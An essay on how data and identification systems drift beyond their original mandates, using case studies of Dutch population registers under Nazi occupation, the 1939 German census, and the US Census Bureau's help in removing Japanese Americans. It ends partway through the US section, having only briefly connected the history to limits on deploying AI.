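# How data and identification systems drift beyond their mandates, and what follows for AI deployment limits

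## What it means for a data system to drift from its mandate

States, companies and aid organisations keep records on people for particular reasons. A census office counts residents so that a country can divide up seats in its parliament, a telephone company logs calls so that it can bill for them, and a refugee agency takes fingerprints so that nobody collects the same ration twice. The records often outlast those reasons, and others find uses for them, such as the police, a tax office, a later government or, in the worst cases, an occupying army. Scholars of technology and surveillance call this function creep. Security agencies now also use general-purpose AI models, which can take up a new task on a written instruction, so a change of use needs no new database. The long history of limits on the use of older data systems is evidence about which limits might hold for these models.

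A system's mandate is the purpose, users and data that its founders authorised when they set it up. The system drifts when people come to use it for purposes beyond that mandate, usually in steps that each look small.

### Koops's definition and Kornweitz's reply

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but hardly anyone had tried to define it before Bert-Jaap Koops (2021). *The concept of function creep* defines it as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each part of the definition matters, as an invented case shows. A town library logs its loans to chase overdue books. The librarians start using the log to choose which titles to reorder. Then the council's youth service asks which children have stopped borrowing, so that it can offer them reading help. A year later, the child-protection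 office uses the same list to decide which families to visit.

The log is the data-processing system, and its proper activity is getting books back. The change is transformative because, by the last step, a tool for managing books has become a tool for judging parents. It is imperceptible because each step resembled the one before, and nobody decided to build a register of suspect families. It is "therewith contestable" because parents can fairly object that the log changed in kind without a debate, though they may still lose that debate. Koops similarly describes people who speak of function creep as pointing out that a change that looks linear is not, and asking for the discussion that nobody held.

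The definition best fits slow, imperceptible change. When an army seizes a population register, it changes the register's use openly, but this still counts as drift in the wider sense because the new use lies outside the mandate.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz objects to what he calls the standard view, that a system has a clear function and departures from it are exceptions. He holds that function creep is the "modus operandi" of any algorithmic system. Developers build face recognition so that customers can put it to new uses. For example, a system that controls entry to company grounds can also track attendance or check for face masks. He also rejects the idea that the original purpose is a neutral baseline, because those with power decide what counts as correct use. His main example is the World Food Programme, the United Nations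 food agency, which announced a partnership with the American data firm Palantir. Red Crescent workers in Syria, who helped collect the agency's biometric data, feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying information to American intelligence. The World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

De Vries (2011) had already made part of this argument in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?"), calling function creep a structural feature of policy-making because policy makers are always looking for new instruments. De Vries thought it almost impossible to prevent. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, are more cautious about calling it inevitable. They note that many studies still treat surveillance technology as spreading by its own logic, and they point to a rival account in which creep happens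 because users are creative.

Kornweitz seems right that purposes are political and that reuse is common, but a few systems that changed cannot establish his claim that all do. In the Syrian case, the danger came from a believable suspicion that somebody might put the database to a new use. Nobody did, so the case does not show drift. If change is routine, that supports the remedy Koops proposes, which is to assess regularly what a system does and make its operators justify or soften any change.

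### Five routes out of a mandate

Systems leave their mandates by at least five routes, and one case can combine several.

Legislators can widen a data system's purpose. Markus Naarttijärvi, who wrote a doctoral thesis on Swedish surveillance law, describes an example in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1973 act let the Swedish police tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom the state wanted to deport but could not, usually no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s, after the murder of the prime minister Olof Palme, two official inquiries refused to extend such powers to the wider public. The government did extend them in 2007, and cited the 1973 act to show that the step was not unprecedented. A 2012 law then gave police and security agencies access to past communications metadata (records of who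 contacted whom, when and from where). They needed no court order or set level of suspicion, only that the data could be of particular importance against crimes that carry two years in prison or more. A power can also reach much further than legislators intended without any change to the text of the law. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, an old judgment that metadata is much less sensitive than content, while the data grew from the numbers a landline had dialled to the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone.

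Officials can also use data informally, without any change in the law. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (2013) describes a police incident database that state law reserved for six purposes. Staff also searched it for gun permit checks and for employment checks that the law did not allow. They did not see this as misuse, probably because they were doing their jobs. Other informal use is for private ends. The Associated Press' *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* reports that officers looked up former partners, neighbours and a journalist who had aired unflattering stories about their department.

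The third route is linkage, the joining of records about the same person from separate systems. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, defines creep to include linking a system meant for one function to a system that has another. For example, Pakistan's authorities linked the national identity system to criminal databases to help investigators, according to *Digital identity architectures* (2023). After such a link, each operator can truthfully report that its own records have not changed. Prins also identifies the loss of data quality as a risk, one that gets less attention than privacy. For example, an address that is good enough for posting a letter may be too old to justify a raid.

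Governments may suspend the rules that protect personal data in an emergency. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) reviewed the role of population data systems (censuses, surveys and population registers) in human rights abuses. They judged that confidentiality laws appear to work well in normal times, but that governments set them aside by statute or decree, or simply ignore them, in a perceived national crisis. Emergency measures can also outlive the emergency. De Graaf and Eijkman (2011), in *Terrorismebestrijding en securitisering* ("Counter-terrorism and securitisation"), report that the share of Dutch people who feared an attack fell from 54% in 2005 to 10% in 2009, while the counter-terrorism measures of those years stayed in force. They accept that the measures may have helped to reduce the threat, but object that some were extended beyond their original targets,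 so that officials stored personal data on more and more citizens under rules meant for terrorists.

Finally, a new power can take over the system by conquest, coup or election. The people who promised confidentiality lose their authority, but the files remain. Seltzer and Anderson call legal safeguards even more precarious under foreign occupation than in a domestic crisis. Unlike in the other routes, good conduct by the system's first operators offers little protection here, except where they chose not to collect data or managed to destroy it.

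### Openly decided change

Not every new use of data is objectionable drift. European data protection law rests on purpose limitation, the rule that nobody may use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that a new use is lawful if it is close enough to the original purpose or has its own legal basis, such as consent or scientific research. Some repurposing does good. Kornweitz cites a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that scored patients' health risks. By adding race, which the algorithm had left out, they found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

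Creep differs from innovation, according to Koops's summary for a talk in Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, in that nobody sufficiently acknowledges the change as one that needs discussion. The Swedish case includes both. In 1973 the legislator acknowledged that phone tapping without ordinary criminal suspicion departed from established norms, and defended it as an exception for a handful of people. In 2007 the government presented a much larger step as nothing new. Parliament passed both acts, so a vote alone does not show that a change was openly decided. A change is openly decided when its proposers describe it as a change, before a body that could refuse it, and in time for the people in the records to object.

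If a government announces from the start that a system will watch people, the system has not drifted when it does so, however objectionable it may be. Legality is also a poor test of drift over the long run, because the law itself can change. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for tracing the people behind AI agents in China, concedes that a power to trace serious criminals may widen to cover minor infractions and civil disputes. Requiring a legal order helps only while the law behind the order stays narrow.

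### When a total can find a person

A data system can help someone find people without handing over names. Seltzer and Anderson sort the data it can supply by precision. Macrodata are totals for large groups or areas, such as a province or a big city. Mesodata are totals for areas so small that the totals can guide action there. Microdata are records about identifiable individuals, typically listing a name or number, an address, and the trait that singles the person out. They add a fourth kind of help, the statistical office's staff and expertise, which can serve a targeting campaign even if the office releases no files.

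The border between macrodata and mesodata depends on the size of the area, how the group is spread across it, and what the user intends to do. In their example, a total for one small village may be useful in an operation, while the same total for a large city would need a breakdown by ward or block. The invented figures below illustrate this. The last column divides the number of residents by the number of group members, which gives roughly how many people a searcher picking at random must check to find one member.

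| Area | Residents | Members of the group | People to check per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province | 800,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
| City in the province | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Village | 150 | 30 | 5 |
| One block in the city | 60 | 45 | 1.3 |
| One lane in the village | 12 | 12 | 1 |

The provincial total may be useful for propaganda or budgeting, but a patrol can learn very little from it about where to go. The village total is enough to plan a search and choose a truck of the right size. If a patrol detained everyone on the city block, three in four of them would belong to the group. The total for the lane is effectively microdata, because everyone who lives there belongs to the group and a street directory supplies their names. Totals of zero also help a patrol by showing which streets to skip.

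A rule against releasing names therefore gives people only limited protection. Statisticians routinely publish macrodata and have generally disclaimed responsibility for harm that others do with it. That position is easy to defend for a provincial total, but much harder to defend for a block-level table that an official has drawn up at an army's request.

### Why a list of cases gives no rate

Any collection of known cases over-represents misuse, because misuse leaves court files, scandals and sometimes official inquiries, while a register used for its stated purpose for eighty years leaves nothing that a historian of misuse would look for. Such a collection also misses the cases that stayed hidden. Seltzer and Anderson describe a widespread silence after misuse, due partly to ignorance and partly to fear among government statisticians that speaking openly would make people less willing to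 answer the next census.

Their list has ten entries, some of them attempts rather than completed misuse. They warn, with good reason, that the cases may not be representative. They started with genocides and forced migrations and looked back for the data systems involved, and six of the ten cases are from the Holocaust. Working backward is a sound way to learn how such systems contribute to atrocities, but it provides almost no evidence of how often a census leads to one.

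The same number of documented cases can result from very different rates of drift. That number equals the number of systems, times the share that drifted, times the share of drift that was discovered. Ten documented cases could come from 20 systems if half drifted and every case was discovered. They could also come from 1,000 systems if 1% drifted and every case was discovered, or if 20% drifted and only one case in twenty was discovered.

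Police databases have the same problem, even though computers log the searches. The Associated Press counted more than 325 firings, suspensions and resignations over database misuse in the United States from 2013 to 2015. It called its tally an undercount, but also said misuse was a tiny fraction of the millions of legitimate queries made each day. In Minnesota, investigations for one fiscal year found that 88 police users had misused driver's licence data, under 1% of the more than 11,000 with access. The state's Office of the Legislative Auditor reviewed the search logs and found that over half of all users had made searches that looked questionable, such as looking up people who shared their surname or disproportionately searching for one sex. Some of those searches surely had good reasons. The true share of users who misused the data lies somewhere between the two figures, but neither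 method is enough to determine where.

To estimate the rate of drift, researchers would need a random sample from a full list of the systems of one kind set up in given countries and years, not just those involved in scandals. They would need each system's written mandate and would have to define drift in advance. They would then follow each system for the same length of time, or count drift per year of operation, since older systems have had more time to drift. To catch informal use, they would need logs of who searched for what, and auditors who pick searches at random and ask for the reason, so that discovery does not depend on a victim's complaint. They would need to treat systems whose records someone has destroyed separately, because the destruction may be a sign of misuse.

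Nobody appears to have done this for a whole country, though Germany has some of the necessary data. The Max Planck Institute's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) catalogued over 3,200 legal provisions that authorise surveillance, but most authorities could not supply reliable figures on how often they used them. The institute's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* (2026) put the catalogue online with 5,256 entries. The researchers plan to add how often agencies use each power once the agencies keep better records.

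## Population registers in occupied Europe, 1933–1945

Many historians regard the registration of Jews as an essential step in their persecution during the Second World War, and the Netherlands is among their most cited examples, as Tammes notes in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* ("The importance of registering Jews for the destruction of Jews", 2009). Dutch officials had completed a comprehensive population register by the time Germany invaded in May 1940, and almost three quarters of the country's Jews then died. It is hard to show that the register explains the deaths, because the authorities in Belgium and France registered Jews too.

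### The Dutch register before the invasion

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, director-general of the Dutch Central Bureau of Statistics, reported rapid progress on a new system that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave". Seltzer and Anderson quote the two benefits he expected, simpler municipal administration and new opportunities for social research, neither of which involved policing. Each municipality kept a card for each resident, and clerks updated it when the person moved. The card also listed the person's religion until the Dutch authorities dropped that entry soon after the war.

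A census records addresses on a single day, so it becomes less useful for finding people as they move house. A continuous register is updated when people move, so whoever controlled the Dutch one had current addresses for the whole country. For a short time, someone could have removed at least some of the other files on Jews. Straight after the Dutch surrender, the economic historian N. W. Posthumus offered to make the Amsterdam Jewish community's own records disappear, but nobody took up the offer, according to *Ondergang* ("Downfall") (Presser, 1965). Presser was a Dutch Jew who lived through the persecution his book describes.

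### The registration of 1941

The Germans defined Jews by descent, so the religion entry did not give them all the information they wanted. Under an order of October 1940, anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents counted as a Jew, as did some people with two. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the German civil administration, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register.

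The order went through at least nine drafts before it went ahead. Presser describes the Dutch side of the negotiation. K. J. Frederiks, the most senior civil servant at the interior ministry, objected to the order in principle, but in the same letter he mentioned that his ministry was preparing an identity card, which the Germans could use for their purpose. One of his department heads then suggested putting special tabs on the existing population cards, so that clerks could see at a glance who was Jewish without needing a separate list. The Dutch also asked that people register in writing, to spare them the distress of appearing in person. The Germans agreed, and the department head recorded his satisfaction. The Dutch officials could feel that they had softened the measure, but German papers show that the occupiers already preferred written forms because they made less work.

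Anyone who failed to register risked five years in prison and the loss of their property. By 30 April 1941, 1,019 of the 1,050 municipalities had done what the order required, and some of the mayors who were late had merely not read the official gazette. The August count was 160,820 people, of whom the Germans classed about 140,000 as Jews. Presser found no one who had refused, though he assumed some had. He thought that people complied out of pride, fear and ignorance of the danger. He also thought that resistance looked pointless to them because they knew they were already listed in several older registers, which nobody had destroyed. If he is right, the peacetime register helped the Germans even where it lacked the facts they needed.

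The forms went to the State Inspectorate of Population Registers in The Hague, headed by J. L. Lentz. His staff used them to build a central register of Jews, and he set up another for the Gypsy population, whose fate Seltzer and Anderson describe as, if anything, worse. In September 1941 Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, recommended the Jewish register to every branch of government, the police and the courts. He stressed that its close tie to the municipal registers would keep it up to date, for instance when somebody moved house. This linkage turned a one-off declaration into a list the police could rely on a year later.

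Lentz also volunteered help. In June 1941 his office told the Germans that it would soon start sorting the records by punch-card machine, and asked which questions they wanted answered first. Early in 1942 he warned them that the general population file contained people with names such as Kohn and Levy who had not registered. By July his inspectorate was ready to search the registers again by religion, family ties and the sound of a surname. The order let anyone in doubt about whether they counted as Jewish ask the occupier for a ruling, and a few people escaped that way. Van den Boomgaard, in *Voor de nazi's geen Jood* ("Not a Jew to the Nazis"), counts over 2,500 Jews who avoided deportation by evading the racial rules.

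### Lentz's identity card

Before the war, Dutch people did not have to carry identity papers. Lentz designed a compulsory card for everyone aged 15 or over, with a photograph, a fingerprint and a signature. Its purple background pattern vanished under a quartz lamp, and the text ink reacted to acetone, a solvent a forger might use. German experts rated it well above their own card, according to *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd* ("Identity card introduced in the Netherlands"). The authorities began issuing it in April 1941, and that summer they ordered municipalities to stamp Jews' cards with a black "J". From January 1942 everyone had to carry the card at all times, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*.

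The card depended on a second file, Lentz's central collection of receipts with photographs and signatures, against which the police could check any card that looked suspicious. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* calls the card harder to forge than those of any other occupied country. Forged cards could still pass, at least in a street check. Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist in the Dutch resistance, worked with blank cards, swapped photographs and altered details, and saved hundreds of people.

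### From the files to arrests

In January 1941, Hans Böhmcker, the German commissioner for Amsterdam, demanded to know how Jews were distributed across the city. Twenty municipal officials produced a first overview within ten days. The city then drew a map on which each black dot stood for ten Jews, as Design Museum Den Bosch's *Each dot = ten Jews* describes. The Germans used this mesodata mainly to debate turning the Jewish neighbourhoods into a ghetto, which they never did. The map could help someone decide which streets to seal off, but it didn't show names or house numbers. The police soon had lists that included both.

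Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, traces how lists of Jewish residents reached the German authorities. The inspectorate made two copies of its card index of Jews and gave one to the Zentralstelle, the German office that selected people for the Westerbork transit camp. The work took months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body the Germans set up to pass on their orders. Unwilling to wait, the German security police had municipalities hand over lists of Jewish residents, province by province, from January 1941, and demanded new ones in 1942. The last arrived in June, and trains to the death camps started in mid-July.

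The office sent people orders to report for transport. From September 1942, about half of those called up in Amsterdam did not appear, though they knew they could be sent to Mauthausen, a concentration camp where they could expect to die, as punishment. The police then had to fetch people from their homes, often at night, and needed current addresses to find them. For those who had left home, the stamped card was the greater danger, because any policeman could ask to see it.

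In October 1942, three months after the deportations began, Lentz thanked the Germans for their favourable view of his work and quoted his inspectorate's motto, "population accounting is service". Early the next year, German officials discussed who should reimburse the inspectorate for sorting the Jews. They concluded that the Dutch state should pay, reasoning that it would save money once the Jews had been deported.

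### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

The Amsterdam population register was a threat to a resistance group that forged identity cards, because a clerk could expose a forgery by looking up the real entry. On 27 March 1943 nine of the group's members went to the building, some in police uniform. They disarmed and sedated the guards and laid them in the zoo next door. They then emptied drawers onto the floor, poured benzene over the papers and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen delayed their response and then used a great deal of water to do further damage.

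The attackers destroyed only about 15% of the records. Many cards were packed too tightly in their cabinets for the fire to damage them, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*. A few thousand more documents were too wet to use. The disorder may have helped more than the fire, because the office could not use the archive for a long time and officials in touch with the resistance slipped false entries into it, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. The Germans executed twelve people for the attack.

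By then the deportations had been running for eight months, and the fire could not destroy the copies in other offices. TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp* reports that in December 1943 a resistance member telegraphed London that permanent forgery was impossible while the central files in The Hague survived, and asked the Royal Air Force to bomb them. Six aircraft destroyed the building in April 1944. According to the Anne Frank House, the raid killed 59 employees, including some who had been secretly falsifying the files to protect people, which the resistance members who requested the raid had not known.

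Destroying records earlier did not always save people either. In Athens, Italian forces destroyed the lists of Jews before withdrawing in 1943, and Rabbi Elia Barzilai and the community's leaders refused a German demand for a new list. The Germans ordered Jews to register at the synagogue, and deported people from the city in March 1944. The loss of the lists gave people more time, but how much this helped depended on whether they could flee or hide.

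### How much registration explains

Seltzer and Anderson report that the death rate among Jews was higher in the Netherlands than anywhere else in occupied western Europe. The table lists their rates alongside Croes's population figures and Tammes's account of how each country registered Jews.

| Country | Jews (approximate) | Death rate | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 73% | Nearly everyone registered in 1941; address changes passed to the central register |
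| Belgium | 66,000 | 40% | Every municipality took part from December 1940; clerks recorded moves |
| France | 320,000 | 25% | Registration from 1940; one official guessed that a tenth stayed away; files good in Paris, poorer in the provinces |

About 46,000 fewer Jews in the Netherlands would have died if the death rate there had matched Belgium's. But the Belgian registers were also thorough. Antwerp hired forty temporary workers to copy each day's changes from the population register onto the cards of Jews. The French forms were less complete, because only married people had to give an address, but Tammes doubts that this was an important cause of the higher survival rate in France.

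Tammes tested whether registering Jews was necessary for mass murder, in which case few should have died where nobody registered them, or only useful, in which case more should have died where registration was complete. He compared 21 countries and areas that were occupied by Germany or collaborated with it, and then all Dutch municipalities. Registration by itself had no significant effect in either comparison.

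The first claim looks wrong. Death rates were higher still in eastern Europe, where there was less registration. In Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian rule, a survivor called the registration superfluous because everyone knew who was Jewish. In the part of France that Italy had occupied, SS men without lists seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised.

The second claim is harder to dismiss. A comparison of 21 places can detect only a large effect, and a list matters less in a small town in Thrace than in Amsterdam, where the police had to find tens of thousands of people. Croes found that Dutch municipalities all registered Jews in the same way, so comparing them cannot show what effect registration had. Suppose that 40% of the Jews in one town and 60% in another would have died without any register, and that registration raised both figures by 20 points. The rates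 become 60% and 80%, but the gap is still 20 points. Croes is therefore right that registration cannot explain why Dutch towns differed, but he goes too far when he rules it out as an explanation of the national rate.

Jewish survival rates varied widely between Dutch towns. Croes and Tammes calculated them for 306 municipalities by comparing the lists of Jewish residents that municipalities had made for the Germans with a memorial book of the dead. The rate was 25% in Amsterdam, 52% in Enschede and 64% in Tilburg. In Winterswijk, near the German border, it was 19%, compared with 59% in neighbouring Aalten. All these people had been through the same registration, so registration alone did not determine whether they survived.

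### Occupation, geography, police and hiding

Croes reviews several other explanations. The historian J. C. H. Blom stresses the type of occupation. The Netherlands had a civil administration in which the SS and the Nazi party were strong, and four of its five leading officials were Austrian Nazis. Belgium and France had military administrations, which were less willing to take part in the persecution. Blom also cites geography, since the Netherlands had few forests and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller reply that 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch men later managed to hide from forced labour. Croes does not find this decisive, because wilder country might still have helped Jews who found no refuge.

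Blom and the historian Bob Moore also suggest that the Dutch were unusually obedient. Croes and Tammes tested this by checking how faithfully local churchgoers voted for the party their clergy recommended. Jews survived at higher rates where churchgoers were more obedient, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The test is weak, though, because obeying a priest might have led a Catholic to disobey the Germans.

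Their evidence on the police is better. In the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents, survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German, which the researchers measured by dismissals after the war. In Utrecht province, the German security police left most of the search for hidden Jews to Dutch detectives, whose superiors barely supervised them. The detectives let many Jews go, some for money, and just over half of the province's Jews survived. In Amsterdam, a band of 54 Dutch Nazis caught about 8,370 Jews for bounties, and the Dutch police arrested about 6,000 more. Croes concludes that the ferocity of this hunt is a likely reason for the high national death rate.

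His own figures suggest that the hunt for Jews in hiding explains a fairly small part of the 33-percentage-point gap in survival between the Netherlands and Belgium. The hunters caught at least 12,000 of the 28,000 or more Jews who hid in the Netherlands, or about 43%, and at most 8,240 of roughly 30,000 in Belgium, or 27%. At the Belgian rate, about 4,300 more people would have survived in the Netherlands, or 3% of its Jewish population. The Dutch numbers are minimums, so the hunt may have mattered more than this. Still, the larger difference is in how many Jews hid at all, which was about one in five in the Netherlands and nearly one in two in Belgium.

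Griffioen and Zeller attribute that difference to German tactics and the help available. In Belgium, violent raids from the start frightened people into hiding, and Jewish organisations already had links with the resistance. In the Netherlands, the Germans relied more on deception and temporary exemptions, and resistance networks developed only around May 1943, when most of the victims were already dead. Croes objects that few exemptions went to Jews outside Amsterdam and that many people went into hiding as early as 1942.

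Lentz's card may be part of the explanation, because people in hiding needed papers to travel or live under another name, and Dutch papers were exceptionally hard to fake. Belgian Jews also had stamped cards, but of lower quality. Neither Tammes nor Croes measured the card's effect separately from that of registration, so its contribution to the death rate is unknown.

Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, from Germany and elsewhere, had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering, which would be further evidence that registration mattered. Croes found no nationwide difference in survival between Jews of German and Dutch nationality, although those of other nationalities survived more often. Both findings may be correct, because his data come from the registration lists, which omit anyone who successfully avoided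 registering. But about 14,500 Germans and 7,300 people of other nationalities did register, so there is little sign of large-scale avoidance. German Jews also held key posts on the Jewish Council in Amsterdam and may have used them to delay the deportation of other German Jews.

On this evidence, registration made arrests easier, especially in large cities, and may have made hiding harder, but it was neither necessary for the murders nor enough to explain why the Dutch rate was so far above the Belgian one.

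### Germany's census of 1939

In Germany itself, statisticians worked for the government that carried out the persecution. Officials counted Jews by religion in the 1933 census and in 1939 also recorded "race" under the Nuremberg Laws, which defined Jews by their grandparents. A regime hostile to Jews added the racial category, so its use against them was not drift.

Scholars disagree about how much census data helped anyone find victims. In *The Nazi Census*, Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth see the 1939 census as the cornerstone of Jewish registration in annexed Austria, and suspect that officials used it to draw up transport lists in early 1941. According to Tammes, Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany doubt this because clerks had not yet copied the addresses onto cards and many of the addresses were out of date. But they think census totals helped the Germans plan the transports.

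The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* rejects the popular claim that punch-card technology found the victims. Machines from a German subsidiary of IBM sorted the census returns and could show how many Jews lived in a given city. To find individuals, the Germans and their helpers used paper records: the membership lists of Jewish communities, parish records of converts, tax files and police registers. They also relied on neighbours, who pointed out Jewish homes or denounced people in hiding, sometimes for a reward. About three quarters of the six million victims lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, where the machines were not available and many Jews lived in easily located, mostly Jewish communities.

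That last point is decisive for the Holocaust as a whole, though less so for cities such as Berlin or Vienna, where planners could use a total to work out how many trains they needed. *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945* (2020) likewise warns against seeing the German registries mainly as instruments of the Holocaust, and describes how storage on paper limited what officials could do with them. Neither argument shows that local registers were harmless, because an old-fashioned list of names in a town hall could be more dangerous than a modern census in the capital if somebody nearby kept it current.

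### Norway and France

No French census had asked about religion since 1872, so when the Germans arrived nobody knew how many Jews lived in France. Seltzer and Anderson call not collecting the data at all the ultimate safeguard, but this safeguard did not last long under the occupation. In 1940 the authorities made Jews declare themselves on a new form, and a police department in the Paris region kept the resulting register up to date. Without census data, officials had to start from nothing and depend on Jews coming forward, which most did.

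Norwegian Jews had to fill in a questionnaire in February 1942 and received identity papers with a "J". That autumn, anyone with a Jewish grandparent had to give the police an address, and the police used these details to arrest more than 500 people. Hundreds of others had already fled to Sweden. The survival rate was close to Belgium's, and the open border with Sweden is an obvious reason why a small and fully registered community did not fare worse.

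Seltzer and Anderson also criticise the heads of the statistical offices in Norway (Gunnar Jahn) and France (Henri Bunle and René Carmille). All three proposed large new data collections for administration as well as statistics, which Seltzer and Anderson argue exposed vulnerable people to further risk. This differs from an occupier seizing a file, because the statisticians themselves proposed the collections.

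Carmille's case is the most contested. An army official and punch-card expert, he built up a national statistical service under the Vichy government. His defenders say he meant the files for a secret mobilisation of the French army and deliberately delayed work that would have identified Jews. He joined the resistance, was arrested by the Germans in 1944, and died in Dachau the following year. His death is strong evidence of which side he was on by then, but it does not settle whether the system was safe to build, because others could use the register once he was no longer there to obstruct them. However, the Paris police kept their register of Jews as a separate file, so arrests made from it cannot simply be blamed on Carmille.

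### Why officials helped

Seltzer and Anderson conclude that ideology, patriotism and fear mattered less in such cases than professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism. In their account, officials saw a chance to build the systems they had long wanted or to make their offices more important. Besides Jahn, Bunle, Carmille and Lentz, they name Richard Korherr, the statistician of SS chief Heinrich Himmler, and two officials of the US Census Bureau. They stress that the harm linked to these men differed greatly.

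Lentz fits the description well. He searched for unregistered people by surname although nobody needed him to, and his letters suggest he took pleasure in doing a difficult job well. Letters to an occupier are poor evidence of private feelings, though, since a frightened man might also write with enthusiasm. In 1943 he asked to resign and the Germans refused, according to *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz*, EHRI's catalogue entry for an archive file on the request. The entry does not give his reasons. Carmille's apparent zeal was partly a cover, if his defenders are right, and an outside observer at the time would have misread him.

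The finding also rests on only seven named men from five countries, a smaller sample than the ten cases suggest. All seven are on the list because they helped or offered to. Ambition and professional pride are common among people who rise to run a national statistical office, so they were probably common among those who refused as well. To show that zeal led to complicity, a historian would need to compare these men with colleagues who refused similar demands.

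Croes's figures provide an independent but indirect check on the claim about ideology. During the occupation the Germans replaced many Dutch mayors, whose offices kept the registers, with National Socialists. Jews in towns with pro-German mayors were no less likely to survive than Jews elsewhere, but pro-German policemen made a measurable difference. This is consistent with clerks keeping the registers in good order whatever their superiors believed, and with conviction mattering more among the people who made the arrests.

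## The United States census and Japanese Americans, 1940–2007

The American census remained under American control during the Second World War, but the bureau's staff gave the army neighbourhood totals that helped it remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The bureau's director also campaigned to lift the confidentiality of answers that people had already given, and Congress later agreed.

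### The promise of 1940

When Americans answered the 1940 census, both the law and presidential proclamations promised that their answers would not be used to harm them. *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer's contribution to a 2006 debate about the bureau's conduct, quotes the 1929 census act, which restricted the answers to statistical purposes, allowed only sworn census employees to see individual forms, and forbade any use of the information "to the detriment of the person or persons" it concerned. In 1910, President William Howard Taft had proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with taxation, military service or law enforcement, and that answering it could harm nobody. Later proclamations repeated those words, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*.

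Officials had already broken Taft's promise of confidentiality during the First World War, when they used the 1910 answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, on the grounds that a proclamation did not have the force of law (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). The 1929 act made confidentiality a legal requirement. A year later the bureau refused to give another federal agency a list of women in Rochester, New York, with their addresses and occupations, and the Attorney General upheld the refusal.

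In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed giving the FBI and the intelligence services access to individual census forms. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had complained that the Census Bureau refused his requests, including one in a case involving a Japanese American. The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition. The administration dropped the proposal because it might discourage people from answering the 1940 census, which was only months away, and looked unwise in an election year.

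In early 1941, with the count and the election over, the administration forced Austin to retire. Within days of taking over, his successor, J. C. Capt, began work on a bill with the same aim. The Senate passed it, but it stalled in the House.

### Tables, maps and a statistician

On 9 December 1941, two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau published the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry, drawn from the race question in the 1940 census. According to Seltzer and Anderson, the bureau gave the military tables by census tract in January 1942. In late February, shortly after President Franklin Roosevelt authorised mass removals, it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to assist the army. They report that it also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The smallest areas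 for which the bureau had published 1930 census data were tracts and wards, which held roughly 5,000 to 12,000 people.

Dedrick also obtained a duplicate set of punch cards on Japanese Americans to produce tables faster than the bureau's publication schedule allowed. Anderson and Seltzer at first thought he had devised the policy, but later found that he was following Capt's instructions. In a March 1942 telegram, Capt told him to work "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices" that did not suit the urgency of the times. Capt added that it was important that the bureau receive official and public recognition for its work. The telegram is better evidence of bureaucratic ambition than Lentz's letters to the Germans, because Capt was writing to a subordinate and had no occupier to please.

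### Why the army did not need names

The army wanted everyone of Japanese ancestry, including citizens, out of the areas it designated, so it did not need to distinguish between individuals. It posted its orders in the street, and anyone who disobeyed risked a year in prison. The people subject to the orders therefore did most of the work of identifying themselves. Planners needed to know where to draw the boundaries of each removal area and how many people to transport and house.

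The War Department's *Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast* (1943) describes an effort to keep communities together and send them to assembly centres near their homes, which required counts for each locality. The Census Bureau's special tables provided the number of Japanese residents and family heads in districts smaller than a county. Small-area totals like these, called mesodata, can guide local action. The county figures below come from the same report.

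| County | Japanese residents, 1940 | Heads of families |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, California | 36,866 | 8,068 |
| King, Washington | 9,863 | 2,200 |
| Hood River, Oregon | 462 | 89 |
| Lake, California | 1 | 1 |

The Los Angeles figure would help an officer estimate how many beds to prepare, but he would need the tract tables and block maps to know which streets to cover first. The Lake County total effectively identified a person, since any neighbour could have named them.

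Names would have been useful for catching people who stayed behind. At a hearing in March 1942, Senator Warren Austin of Vermont suggested that the army could compare its list of evacuees with the names and addresses in the census.

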